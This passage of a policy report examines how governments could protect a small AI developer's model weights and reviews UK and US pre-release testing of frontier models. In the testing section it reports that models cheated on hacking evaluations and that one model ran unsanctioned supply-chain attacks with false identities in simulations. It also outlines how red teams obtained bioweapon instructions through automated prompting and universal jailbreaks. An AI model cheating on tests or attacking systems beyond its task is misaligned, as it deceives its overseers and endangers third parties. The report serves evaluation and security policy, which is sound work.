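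Large-scale training fits the design much less well. Researchers change the code constantly, and each change would need testing and a new signature. Huge quantities of data have to come in, and any of it could be poisoned. Guo and Tomlinson report that at the scale of the newest AI data centres hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run that lasts several weeks. Software can work around many failures, but people still have to go in to replace broken parts, and the building is meant to have almost nobody in it. A training site also holds more worth stealing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists proprietary algorithms and training data alongside the weights.

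RAND says proven technology is enough to build these facilities today. A month earlier, Gekker and colleagues estimated that laboratories need at least five years to reach SL5. The two claims are compatible if the estimate refers to a laboratory's whole operation, including its research, training and products, because RAND is describing one narrow kind of building. But RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so its confidence is based on engineering argument rather than on a facility that has withstood an attack.

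### From feasibility study to full-scale sites

Nevo's proposal for IFP would move from inference to training in stages. CAISI and the Defense and Energy Departments would start with a feasibility study. They would check whether existing government or commercial buildings could be converted, write detailed construction requirements, and work out the legal powers and the operating model.

The Defense or Energy Department would then fund or build small pilot sites that run models but do not pretrain them. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) The pilots would test individual SL5 components, train staff, serve government clients and take in other models in an emergency. For example, if government testers found that Alder's model gave real help with a biological weapon, Alder could move it to a pilot site within days or weeks instead of waiting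 years for a building. Nevo doesn't say whether the pilots would allow the lighter retraining that Alder might use to correct the fault, and moving the model would not affect copies that thieves had already made.

Full-scale sites would follow once the pilots succeeded. Nevo puts their cost at tens of billions of dollars but gives no breakdown, computing capacity or running costs, so the cost of hosting one developer can't be estimated from it. The government would own the sites and run them through partnerships like those at the Energy Department's national laboratories, where contractors manage public facilities. The military would handle physical security, and intelligence agencies would watch for spies. AI laboratories, chipmakers, cloud companies and specialist builders would take part.

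Nevo also wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them, using unknown software flaws, break-ins and insiders' passwords. Few commercial testers could legally or practically do the same. These tests may be the most useful part of the proposal for a government-hosted facility, because a design on paper is little evidence of how the building would hold up against a top intelligence service.

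The White House memorandum of June 2026 gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap that should include high-security AI computing facilities, if Congress provides the money. Those facilities would be for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security users. The memorandum does not provide for hosting commercial developers such as Alder.

### Separating rival tenants

A facility for new entrants would hold the weights of several competitors. Thiergart and colleagues designed for one company at a time, and Nevo does not describe the tenants of the full-scale sites, so the rules for sharing the facility have to come from work on commercial data centres.

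Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in such facilities. Customers want their data to stay private, model owners want to protect their weights and methods, and the operator has to protect the facility from malicious code that either might bring in. Commercial operators often make the dilemma worse by renting out fractions of a chip to keep it busy. If the chip does not clear its memory properly after one job, the next tenant can read what is left. An attacker can also break out of a virtual machine, the software partition that is supposed to contain each tenant, or infer a neighbour's activity from timing and other side effects. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that other tenants, or someone with access to the wiring, can intercept weights while a model is answering questions.

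The safest response is to share less. Alder would have its own enclave, and no rival would use its chips, storage or internal network. The companies would share the outer walls, guards, electricity supply and vetted staff. This wastes computing capacity, because other companies can't borrow Alder's idle chips. Before permanently reassigning a chip to another company, the host would have to wipe it and check its firmware, the built-in software that can stay infected after someone reinstalls everything else.

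The SL5 draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which greatly affects how much tenants could share. Separate racks would let dozens of small companies use one site. If every enclave needed its own building, the tenants would share little more than perimeter security. The draft also leaves open how to isolate the power, cooling and fire systems that connect shielded areas. Even with perfect separation between enclaves, keeping many companies' weights at one address would make the site a more attractive target.

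### Who holds the keys, and what the host can see

Alder would be handing its most valuable asset to a landlord, and possibly one that also regulates it or buys from its competitors. Confidential computing, in which chips process data inside protected hardware that even the machine's operator can't look into, offers a partial answer. It works in four steps:

1. Alder encrypts the weights and keeps the key.
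2. The facility's machine produces a signed report on its hardware and software. This is called attestation.
3. Alder's key service compares the report with a list of approved configurations and releases the key only if they match.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and runs the model.

NVIDIA describes this sequence for its own products, and also promotes a version in which a developer keeps exclusive control of weights on a customer's premises. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic have published a design that protects users' data as well as the weights. Irregular says that such systems can remove the need for any party to trust the others. Both NVIDIA and Irregular have a commercial interest, and Irregular's claim is too strong for a government-hosted facility, because the host has physical possession of the machines and, as Thiergart and colleagues note,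 commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attack. Confidential computing would stop a curious administrator, but Alder would still have to trust the host not to open up the hardware.

Leaving the whole key with Alder would also defeat part of the purpose. A bribed Alder employee, or a hacker who broke into Alder's key service, could decrypt any copy of the encrypted file. The SL5 draft suggests splitting secrets between people so that no one can act alone. A shared facility could extend this by giving Alder one part of the key and the host another. Neither could then move the weights alone, although either could stop the model from running. None of these designs covers splitting a key between a company and a government host.

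Even with the memory protected, the host would see how much data went in and out and when, how much electricity Alder used, and who entered the building. It might need to see more to do its job. Guo and Tomlinson advise operators to log questions and answers, partly to catch anyone who queries a model on a massive scale to train an imitation. If the host kept the log, officials could read Alder's customers' conversations. If Alder kept it inside the enclave, the host would have to trust Alder to watch for abuse.

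Signed code raises a more serious version of the same difficulty. A reviewer has to read Alder's training code to judge whether it could leak the weights, and that code contains the methods Alder most wants to hide from its rivals. If government staff review the code, they will learn every tenant's secrets. Alder could review and sign its own code instead, but then a disloyal engineer might get a tool that copies the weights approved. This conflict doesn't arise in the draft's design, because the company that writes the code also runs the enclave.

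### How Alder's people would work

Alder's engineers would spend most of their day on the wider isolated network, outside the weight enclave. They could write code freely there and try it on lower-risk models, though automated experiments would be confined to restricted machines. To use the protected model, they would submit their code to be tested and signed, wait for the job to run, and receive the results through the capped link. Fixing a mistake that takes ten minutes to find in an open session might require a second round of review. The draft does not estimate the delay.

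In *Security*, Thiergart warned that it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to the desert where the data centres are, and that strict compartments between teams would reduce productivity too much. The draft's remote offices avoid the first problem. Alder could keep a shielded room in its own city with an encrypted line to the site, but two people with the highest level of vetting would have to be present whenever the room was in use. Covering every hour of the week with two such people takes at least nine full-time staff, almost a quarter of Alder's workforce. The host could supply these staff for all tenants at the main site, and Alder would need only enough to cover office hours in its own room.

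Alder's customers face a bigger obstacle, because the SL5 network has no publicly accessible systems. The draft allows a company to use its model internally but not to offer it as a service over the internet. It is written mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating AI research, on the assumption that the model will earn more through that work than through sales. A new entrant, by contrast, needs paying customers soon. A facility that served them would have to accept an outside connection and rely on weaker protections, such as the rate-limited gateways that Guo and Tomlinson suggest for some high-security data centres. A government host would therefore probably have to offer most new developers something closer to SL3 or SL4, and keep SL5 for models too dangerous to sell.

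## What have governments already provided?

No government openly runs such a facility for new developers, but some provide parts of one to other users. The United States runs a commercial model on a classified computer, several countries lend supercomputers to researchers, and the American and British governments help small firms defend themselves against hackers. American officials have also talked for years about secure offices that several companies could share.

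### A commercial model on a classified computer

The closest thing to a hosted model is at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced an agreement to run one of the company's reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network that year, and by August it was running o3, one of OpenAI's most advanced models. Researchers there and at two other nuclear security laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share it for work such as studying how plutonium ages. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) described this as the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind.

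The classified network protects the government's secrets more than OpenAI's. It lets scientists use the model on material they could never send to a company's servers. The laboratory's guards and isolation protect the copy of o3 on Venado, but OpenAI had already trained the model elsewhere and was selling access to it, so the company still had to protect the original weights on its own systems. OpenAI also kept some say over how the laboratory used the model, because OpenAI researchers with security clearances help review proposed uses.

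Neither announcement gives a price or a measured security result. Los Alamos mentions hundreds of applications of OpenAI's models across the national laboratories, which shows that scientists use the models but not how secure the weights are. A classified network probably provides some of the isolation that RAND asks for at SL5, but no public assessment rates Venado on RAND's scale.

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to congressional leaders in May 2026 that Venado "remains the exception" because the federal government has invested too little in such computers. Lehane asked for a permanent reserve of secure chips, data centres and operators, comparable to the national petroleum reserve. OpenAI would benefit as a supplier. The reserve would run finished models for the government's own missions and would not give start-ups a place to train theirs.

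The national laboratories are taking on more work with AI companies. Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 for laboratories and industry to build scientific AI models together. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the appeal of these partnerships to the laboratories' decades of scientific data and their simulations, which can produce measurements that have never existed before. A developer that takes part may get data it could not buy. The money is for building new models and does not cover protecting the weights a company stores on its own systems.

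CSIS also warns that these partnerships create new risks. Weapons systems sit on isolated networks, but AI training and data preparation often take place on more open systems around them. A spy who wanted only a company's model might also get nuclear information. Officials might mistake a commercial theft for an attempt to scout the nuclear arsenal, and retaliate much more strongly. CSIS thinks this could deter some thieves but make any attack that happens more dangerous. A government that put start-ups on a weapons laboratory's site would face the same problem.

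### Public computers for researchers

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives free computing time to researchers, students, non-profits and some small businesses, using government machines and donations from companies such as Microsoft and NVIDIA. Nagar and Eaves estimate its capacity at the equivalent of about 5,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, about twice the number of comparable chips in Venado. GovCIO Media & Research's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* reports that the pilot has supported more than 500 research projects and 5,000 students, and that the National Science Foundation has sought an operator for a permanent centre. These figures don't measure how well the pilot protects against theft.

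NAIRR has a secure branch, NAIRR Secure, which the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health are developing, according to an unofficial copy of the pilot's website. The security work that NAIRR's partners describe protects data, not model weights. OpenMined's *Two Years In*, for example, reports on a project at Concordia University Wisconsin that studied why students stay or drop out, using several institutions' student records, which US privacy law protects. A statute published by GovInfo orders a separate pilot of secure computing enclaves to protect federally funded research data and help regional universities comply with the rules on sensitive information. An enclave built to protect data could in principle protect weights too, but a system that satisfies privacy rules has not necessarily been tested against the kind of attack that a foreign intelligence service would mount.

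Britain also lends out time on its public AI computers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. According to Nagar and Eaves, British proposals for a public reserve were aimed at researchers, civil society and early-stage organisations, so a start-up might get time on one of these computers. There is no sign that the state would then protect the start-up's weights.

Companies can apply for free computing time from EuroHPC, the European Union's shared supercomputing programme, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. In return, they must commit to publishing the results of their work, so a developer that wants to keep its methods secret might prefer to rent chips.

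The clearest case of a company developing models on government computers is in China, where Nagar and Eaves report that Huawei trained some of its Pangu models on supercomputers belonging to the state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory. But Huawei is a very large company and leads the construction of China's public computing grid with the laboratory, so its experience is a poor guide to what a forty-person company could expect. The case also doesn't show how well the laboratory protected the weights.

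As far as their public descriptions show, none of these programmes protects a new entrant's own weights during development. Alder might be able to borrow computers from a government, but it would have to protect its model itself.

### Free cyber defence for small firms

Governments have much more experience of defending small companies' ordinary networks. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* describes four services that the agency offers to firms that supply the US military (the defence industrial base, or DIB). The Pentagon pays, so the services are free to the firms.

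The simplest service is a filter that checks every web address a company's computers look up against a list of malicious sites, drawn partly from the NSA's own intelligence on foreign hackers, and blocks any match. The agency also scans a company's internet-facing systems for weaknesses and shares unpublished warnings about attacks on defence suppliers. Finally, it provides automated penetration testing. Software from Horizon3.ai attacks the company's internal network as an outside hacker or a disloyal employee might, lists the weaknesses it finds, and tries again after the company has fixed them. Any firm with a defence contract or access to non-public defence information can join, and signing up sometimes takes less than half an hour.

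MeriTalk reported that Bailey Bickley, who runs the NSA's work with defence suppliers, said nobody can expect a small business to defend itself against China on its own. This reason for helping suppliers applies equally to AI start-ups. Some AI companies already count as suppliers, including those whose models the military is adopting, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025).

CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, offers free scans to a wider group, including hospitals and water companies. The scans check their internet-facing systems for known flaws.

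The British scheme is the closest match to Alder, because it is for young technology companies and doesn't require a government contract. A security professional visits the company, checks it against a framework from the National Protective Security Authority (part of MI5) and the National Cyber Security Centre (part of GCHQ), and writes a report with recommendations. *Funding for Secure Innovation Security Reviews* adds that the professional checks the company's progress after six months, and that the company can get a £300 voucher towards a basic security certificate. The review covers people and premises as well as computers, which matters because many firms neglect both. According to figures cited by the UK government, 39% of companies have only one protective security or cyber measure, and 55% don't screen staff before hiring them.

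Most of the American figures come from *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO (Congress's audit office), and from two Security Boulevard articles on CISA's own data: *CISA Cites Modest Progress in Reducing CVEs* (2023) and *Critical Infrastructure Seeing Benefits of Government Program, CISA Says* (2025).

| | NSA services | CISA scanning | UK security reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
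| Price to the organisation | Free | Free | £500, with the government paying another £2,500 |
| Scale | GAO counted about 1,600 participants in August 2025 | Security Boulevard reported about 3,500 organisations in 2023 | 500 places, first come, first served |
| Reported result | Penetration testing found over 50,000 weaknesses at about 200 firms, which fixed more than 70% of them | Known flaws that hackers were already using fell by almost 20% per network | Participants endorsed the scheme |

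### What the results measure

The NSA reaches a small share of the companies it could help. Its 1,600 participants are 0.8% of the roughly 200,000 defence suppliers that GAO estimates exist. The NSA puts the total at more than 100,000 and the head of Horizon3.ai puts it at about 300,000, which would make the share between 0.5% and 1.6%. Enrolment is growing, though more slowly than planned for some services. Horizon3.ai expected penetration testing to expand from 200 firms to 1,000 in 2025, but GAO counted just over 500 by August.

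The testing finds serious problems at the firms that do join. In one case, the software took five minutes to reach more than three million files at a research company, some of them about nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. Defense One's *Small defense firms are tempting targets for nation-state hackers* (2025) also describes the incident. Across 20,000 hours of testing, the median time to take over a company's whole network was 13 minutes, and the fastest was 77 seconds. Compromising a user's login for Amazon's cloud took 89 minutes, which Infosecurity Magazine says may mean that cloud systems are generally safer. This is slightly reassuring for Alder, which rents its computers from a cloud provider.

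The repair figures are harder to interpret. Firms had an average of 250 weaknesses each, and fixing 70% of them leaves about 75 per firm. Some of these will be trivial, but a thief may need only one. The number of weaknesses fixed is also a poor measure of how many thefts the service prevented, and the NSA has not published that figure. It does report that the protection for just over 20 suppliers to US forces in Europe blocked more than 3.4 million threats, 3.2 million of them directly because of information from the agency. This suggests that government intelligence contributes a lot, although a good commercial filter might have caught many of the same threats.

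None of the published results includes a comparison group of similar organisations that did not take part. Infosecurity Magazine says that firms in the NSA's testing programme fixed flaws much faster than the industry standard. But those firms volunteered, and firms that volunteer for a security test may well act on its findings faster anyway. CISA's data come from organisations that signed up for scanning, and some of them would have installed updates without it. Even so, the number of risky services they left open to the internet fell by 1% or less, and CISA called the effect of its wider security goals "moderate".

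The British evidence is thinner. Business West's *New secure innovation service earns strong endorsement* reports that young technology firms like the scheme, which is evidence of satisfaction rather than better security. The visit and the six-month follow-up can show whether a company improved, but not whether it would have improved without the review. If more than 500 companies applied, the government could have allocated the places by lottery and inspected both groups a year later. Such a trial would have been cheap, since the subsidy for all 500 places, at £2,500 a review, comes to £1.25 million.

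### A protected place to work

The Pentagon has started to offer small suppliers a protected cloud to work in, which is closer to an enclave than scanning is. One pilot, Valion Cloud, had 75 participants in July 2025, and the Army is developing a larger one called NCODE. Small firms may find it too expensive to put the required controls in place one by one and then prove that they work (U.S. Army, *Army to pilot secure, cloud environment for small businesses*, 2024).

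NCODE offers companies office software in a defended cloud, which helps them meet a federal standard with 110 requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. According to the U.S. Army's *Industry Event- Next-generation Commercial Operations in Defended Enclaves (NCODE)*, later versions will add tools for programmers and engineers. Summit 7's *What is NCODE?* gives a budget of $49 million over five years and describes a pilot for up to 1,000 firms, due to start in May 2026. It estimates that each participant will save about $100,000, though participants still pay for the outside assessment. Summit 7 sells the service, so it may overstate the savings.

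The suppliers have already had to decide how far to separate their customers. Some put every company in one shared environment, while others give each company its own section of the cloud and share only support and monitoring. Summit 7 chose separate sections because customers worried about who would own their data. AI developers would have the same worry and much more to lose.

Demand for NCODE depends heavily on a Pentagon rule that makes suppliers certify their cybersecurity. The US Small Business Administration estimates that a small firm could spend up to $593,800 on compliance if it needs an outside assessor (SBA, 2026). The rule's next phase would have applied to more than 120,000 small businesses, with only about 100 approved assessors, but the government postponed it in July 2026. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported in September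 that officials were studying contractors' comments before changing the programme. If they relax the rule, fewer firms will have a reason to move into the protected cloud. A free secure facility for AI start-ups could also struggle to attract tenants if no rule requires them to improve their security.

### Shared classified workspaces

Work on classified material needs stronger protection: an approved room, vetted people, and a connection to a secret network. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* proposes that private operators build such rooms and rent them to small companies and universities. An independent operator would manage the building and networks for all tenants.

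The present system approves each site for a particular customer and contract. Building a site takes a small company several years and often costs more than it can afford. Contracting officers with urgent needs tend to pick a supplier that already has one, so a newcomer may be unable to win the contract that would justify building its own.

In a survey of over 800 companies that the Texas National Security Review published in January 2024, 44% ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This is strong evidence of demand from companies that want government work, but weaker evidence about companies like Alder, which could sell its model to ordinary businesses without such access.

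Under the proposed law, the Pentagon would have 180 days to start a five-year pilot and would seek contracts with private operators. It would have to report each year on requests for approval, the number of inspectors, and its efforts to speed up the process. According to the proposal, the pilot would cost the Pentagon nothing because commercial operators are willing to provide the space. Tenants would presumably pay rent, so the government would mainly be supplying permission and network connections, not a free facility. For a small firm, though, permission may be harder to get than a facility.

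Congress had already supported the idea twice, in the defence authorisation act for 2018 and the intelligence authorisation act for 2022. The Federation of American Scientists found "little measurable progress" afterwards, even though senior Pentagon officials acknowledged the problem at a hearing in March 2024. The delay is therefore the only outcome to compare with the other programmes. The obstacle was apparently that several agencies have to agree on who may use a site, how to approve it, and which networks it may connect to, rather than a lack of buildings or willing operators.

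Approval doesn't guarantee good security, either. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) found that the agency overseeing contractors' classified facilities documented over 800 security violations and over 1,000 open vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2025, when it carried out more than 4,600 reviews. A shared site would need continuing inspection, and one careless tenant could put all the others at risk.

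### What would carry over to AI weights

Free scanning would give Alder some protection even against a state. Bickley told the Black Hat security conference that Chinese hackers' favourite way into a network is still a publicly known flaw that the owner has not repaired. They have no need to use an expensive, undiscovered flaw on a company that has left a known one unrepaired. If the NSA or CISA helped Alder to repair its known flaws, Alder would escape many attacks in which hackers search the whole internet for weak targets.

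A state targeting Alder's model could still use an undiscovered flaw or bribe an engineer, and the scan would detect neither. The NSA's web filter would probably not detect an employee copying the weights to an ordinary storage service. These services can help with parts of SL1 and SL2. The British reviews also cover hiring and premises, but a single visit and a report fall far short of the continuing insider programme that RAND expects at SL3.

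The government could reuse NCODE's method of separating tenants, and perhaps its contracts, but NCODE's cloud is for email and documents, not for training a model. A shared classified workspace is more secure and its occupants are vetted, but it is also designed for office work. Its vetting and approval procedures would be more useful than the space itself, if the government could carry them out quickly enough.

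The NSA's warnings would be the easiest service to extend. The agency already collects the intelligence, has a sign-up process for small firms, and includes some AI companies among its users. It would mainly need to change its eligibility rule so that a developer with dangerous technology but no defence contract could join. Alder would then learn who was attacking companies like it and how, but would still need people with the skill and time to act on the warnings.

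Venado offers the strongest protection of any programme now running, and it shows that a leading developer is willing to put its weights on a government machine. OpenAI supplied a finished model, and it had its own security team and staff who already held clearances. Alder would have none of these, and would want to change its model every day.

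## What do government testers do, and what have they found?

Governments have gone much further with testing than with secure hosting. British and American officials now test some of the most advanced models before public release, and they don't charge the developers.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the larger provider. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by that December. CAISI, the American provider, has about $10 million a year. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased leading models.

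Those totals are hard to compare because AISI counted models and CAISI counted evaluations, and a single model can go through several evaluations. AISI's budget also pays for research grants and studies of subjects such as persuasion by chatbots, so the gap in testing capacity is probably smaller than the gap in budgets.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could now test models from five large American developers, none of which was Alder's size.

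### One model's timetable

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, and the dates when two outside groups tested it are public. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports when AISI tested the model's hacking ability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers biology. SecureBio is a private group, but its account shows how testers and a developer pass a model back and forth.

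| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the model |
| 30 October | SecureBio sends OpenAI its first findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions, as candidates for launch |
| 10–13 November | AISI runs its hardest hacking test |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 1 December | AISI publishes its hacking results |

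Testing begins with a voluntary agreement. CAISI's agreements cover joint research and tests before and after release, and they allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can take part. AISI tests models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under wider memoranda of understanding between those companies and the British government.

The developer then supplies the model, often in several versions. Safeguards usually have two layers. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and separate filters check questions and answers. OpenAI gave SecureBio one version with both layers working, another with the biological filters off, and a third with neither layer. According to NIST, developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards.

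Testers ask for these versions because a refusal can hide an ability. If a fully protected model refuses to plan a cyber-attack, the tester learns that the safeguard worked but not whether the model could have planned the attack. The unprotected version also better shows what a thief could do with stolen weights.

Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published an estimate of the staff time a developer has to supply, but the tasks are fairly clear. Someone has to negotiate the agreement. Engineers prepare the different versions and keep them running, and someone who knows the model answers the testers' questions. Safety staff then reproduce the findings, fix what they can and send back a new version, as OpenAI did for SecureBio within a week of the first findings. If Alder assigned three people for five weeks, that would take 15 person-weeks, or 7.5% of its total working time in that period.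 This is only a guess, and the percentage understates the burden because the same three people would probably also be preparing the launch.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

Hacking tests range from small puzzles to attacks on whole simulated networks. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, which is a simulated network, the model has to chain many steps together and recover from its mistakes. An AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models on two ranges, one involving a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

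Testers need to check scores by hand, because a model can reach the goal in a way that the test's designers meant to rule out. Without transcripts of the model's attempts, a tester might mistake the use of a loophole for skill. When US AISI (2024), as CAISI was then called, tested OpenAI's o1 with Britain's AISI, its staff also reviewed transcripts of the model's attempts at Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. In July 2026, Britain's AISI reported cheating in every one of its tests of hacking ability.

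According to the AI Security Institute, the best models in 2023 could complete small hacking tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. By 2025, they had started to complete ones that typically require more than ten years of experience.

Biological and chemical tests are less direct. Testers cannot safely ask a model to make a pathogen, so they mostly measure its knowledge and planning. AISI has used sets of hundreds of automatically scored questions, and longer tasks that resemble a scientist's requests for help. In October 2026 it also tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, a developer gains little by restricting access to such a tool. None of these tests shows whether a novice with the model's help could do the laboratory work.

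GPT-6.2 Astra's results differed by subject. Compared with earlier models, SecureBio found mixed changes in biology, with no distinct jump, while AISI found a large advance in hacking. A government that tested only one of these subjects would have got a misleading picture of the model.

AISI also tests what models do when nobody has asked for anything harmful. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's earlier model created false identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. AISI had not sanctioned these attacks, and it found them more often than with previous OpenAI models. The testers designed the situations, so the 29.2% figure doesn't predict how often the model would do this in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative if they faced the same situations.

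### The Zero Energy range

AISI spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separate groups of accounts and computers, for the company's offices, its management systems and its research. Each model started on an ordinary attacker's machine, without login details. Its only instruction was to take control of the research group's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password.

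| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of the 11 that finished | None |
| Median time to succeed | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Twelve successes out of 12 are strong evidence, but they don't prove that the model would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 attempts about one time in 20.

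A misconfigured router in the test set-up made the task easier by letting the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also notes that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. The result therefore shows what the models can do once they have a foothold, but it is weak evidence about whether an ordinary customer could get the same help.

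The defences had other gaps. An important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and no security team was watching. A real company might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so it offered fewer ways in. AISI plans a version with two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which would test breaking in separately from moving around afterwards.

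Some coverage said that the model did in five hours what had taken people five months. Thesis9 points out that this compares attacking the range with building it. Nobody has reported how long skilled human attackers would need. Tests like this can lose their value quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a weakly defended AISI range. By November, the two best OpenAI models differed only in time and cost on AISI's hardest range, not in whether they succeeded.

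### How the test budget changes the answer

Testers normally cap the number of tokens a model may use on each task, which keeps tests affordable and results comparable. According to the AI Security Institute, raising the cap seldom changed the result until recently, because many models soon got stuck. Newer models can use the extra tokens to explore, check their work and recover from failed attempts.

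AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) measured how models' performance changed as their token budgets increased. About 8% of AISI's small hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. On software tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. No model could finish The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

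The difference is clearest in AISI's measure of task length, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. One recent model's figure was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. For the best models, the same increase in tokens raised the figure from roughly two hours to 14. A minister who saw only the result from the smaller token budget would greatly underestimate what the model could do.

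Token budgets also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the task length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models released in the year before the study, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. With a small budget, older and newer models can perform fairly similarly because neither has enough tokens to finish the hard tasks.

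In Zero Energy, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. A cap of 2.5 million would have stopped it about 3% of the way through, and AISI would probably have recorded a failure. The median run cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that rate, one attempt at each of 78 tasks would cost at most about $450 with the low cap and $9,000 with a cap of 50 million. AISI could easily afford either, but the cost multiplies with repeated attempts, more models and harder tasks. According to the study's footnotes, tasks that take a human a week would use billions of tokens.

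More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI found the largest gains where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and it has tested the link between human time and tokens only in hacking and software. It now runs models at several budgets and is looking for ways to forecast results at large budgets from results at small ones. Until it can, any reported failure should include the token budget used. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure at Zero Energy is weaker evidence than the success of the models that followed it, since AISI accepts that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed the result.

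### Breaking the safeguards

The testers use the ability tests to estimate what an unprotected model could do. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, then measures how hard it is to get the protected model to do those things.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) carries a New York Times account of one session by AISI's red team. The team asked a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. The team then used a program to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and the chatbot eventually listed materials and equipment and gave step-by-step instructions. The newspaper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name, so readers can't tell whether the developer has fixed the weakness.

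The most valuable findings are universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. Beaumont reported that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. A separate exercise with the security company Grey Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. These totals depend heavily on what counts as one vulnerability, and neither came with a figure for how many the developers fixed.

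The time needed to find a universal jailbreak is a better measure of progress. When AISI compared models from successive generations in 2025, its red team needed minutes for the earlier one and several hours for the later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. This is good evidence that developers can strengthen their safeguards. But these are the times a skilled team needed to find a jailbreak for the first time, and once someone publishes the method, others may need only minutes to copy it.

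In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does most of the searching, an attacker may need mainly computing time to get past a safeguard that would take an expert a working day. AISI has found a way past safeguards often enough that a developer should treat them as a way to delay attackers, and use that time to spot and block suspicious accounts.

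### Did the tests change what companies released?

The tester's findings are only advice, and the developer decides what to fix and whether to release the model. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the findings strengthen safeguards and help companies consider the risks when making release decisions. CAISI's agreements likewise aim at "voluntary product improvements".

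The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from SecureBio, although it is a private tester. With the biological filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request in the test. The fix strengthened the model's own refusals, which would matter if the filters failed or if someone stole the model and ran it without them. Ordinary customers could not have exploited the weakness, because the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

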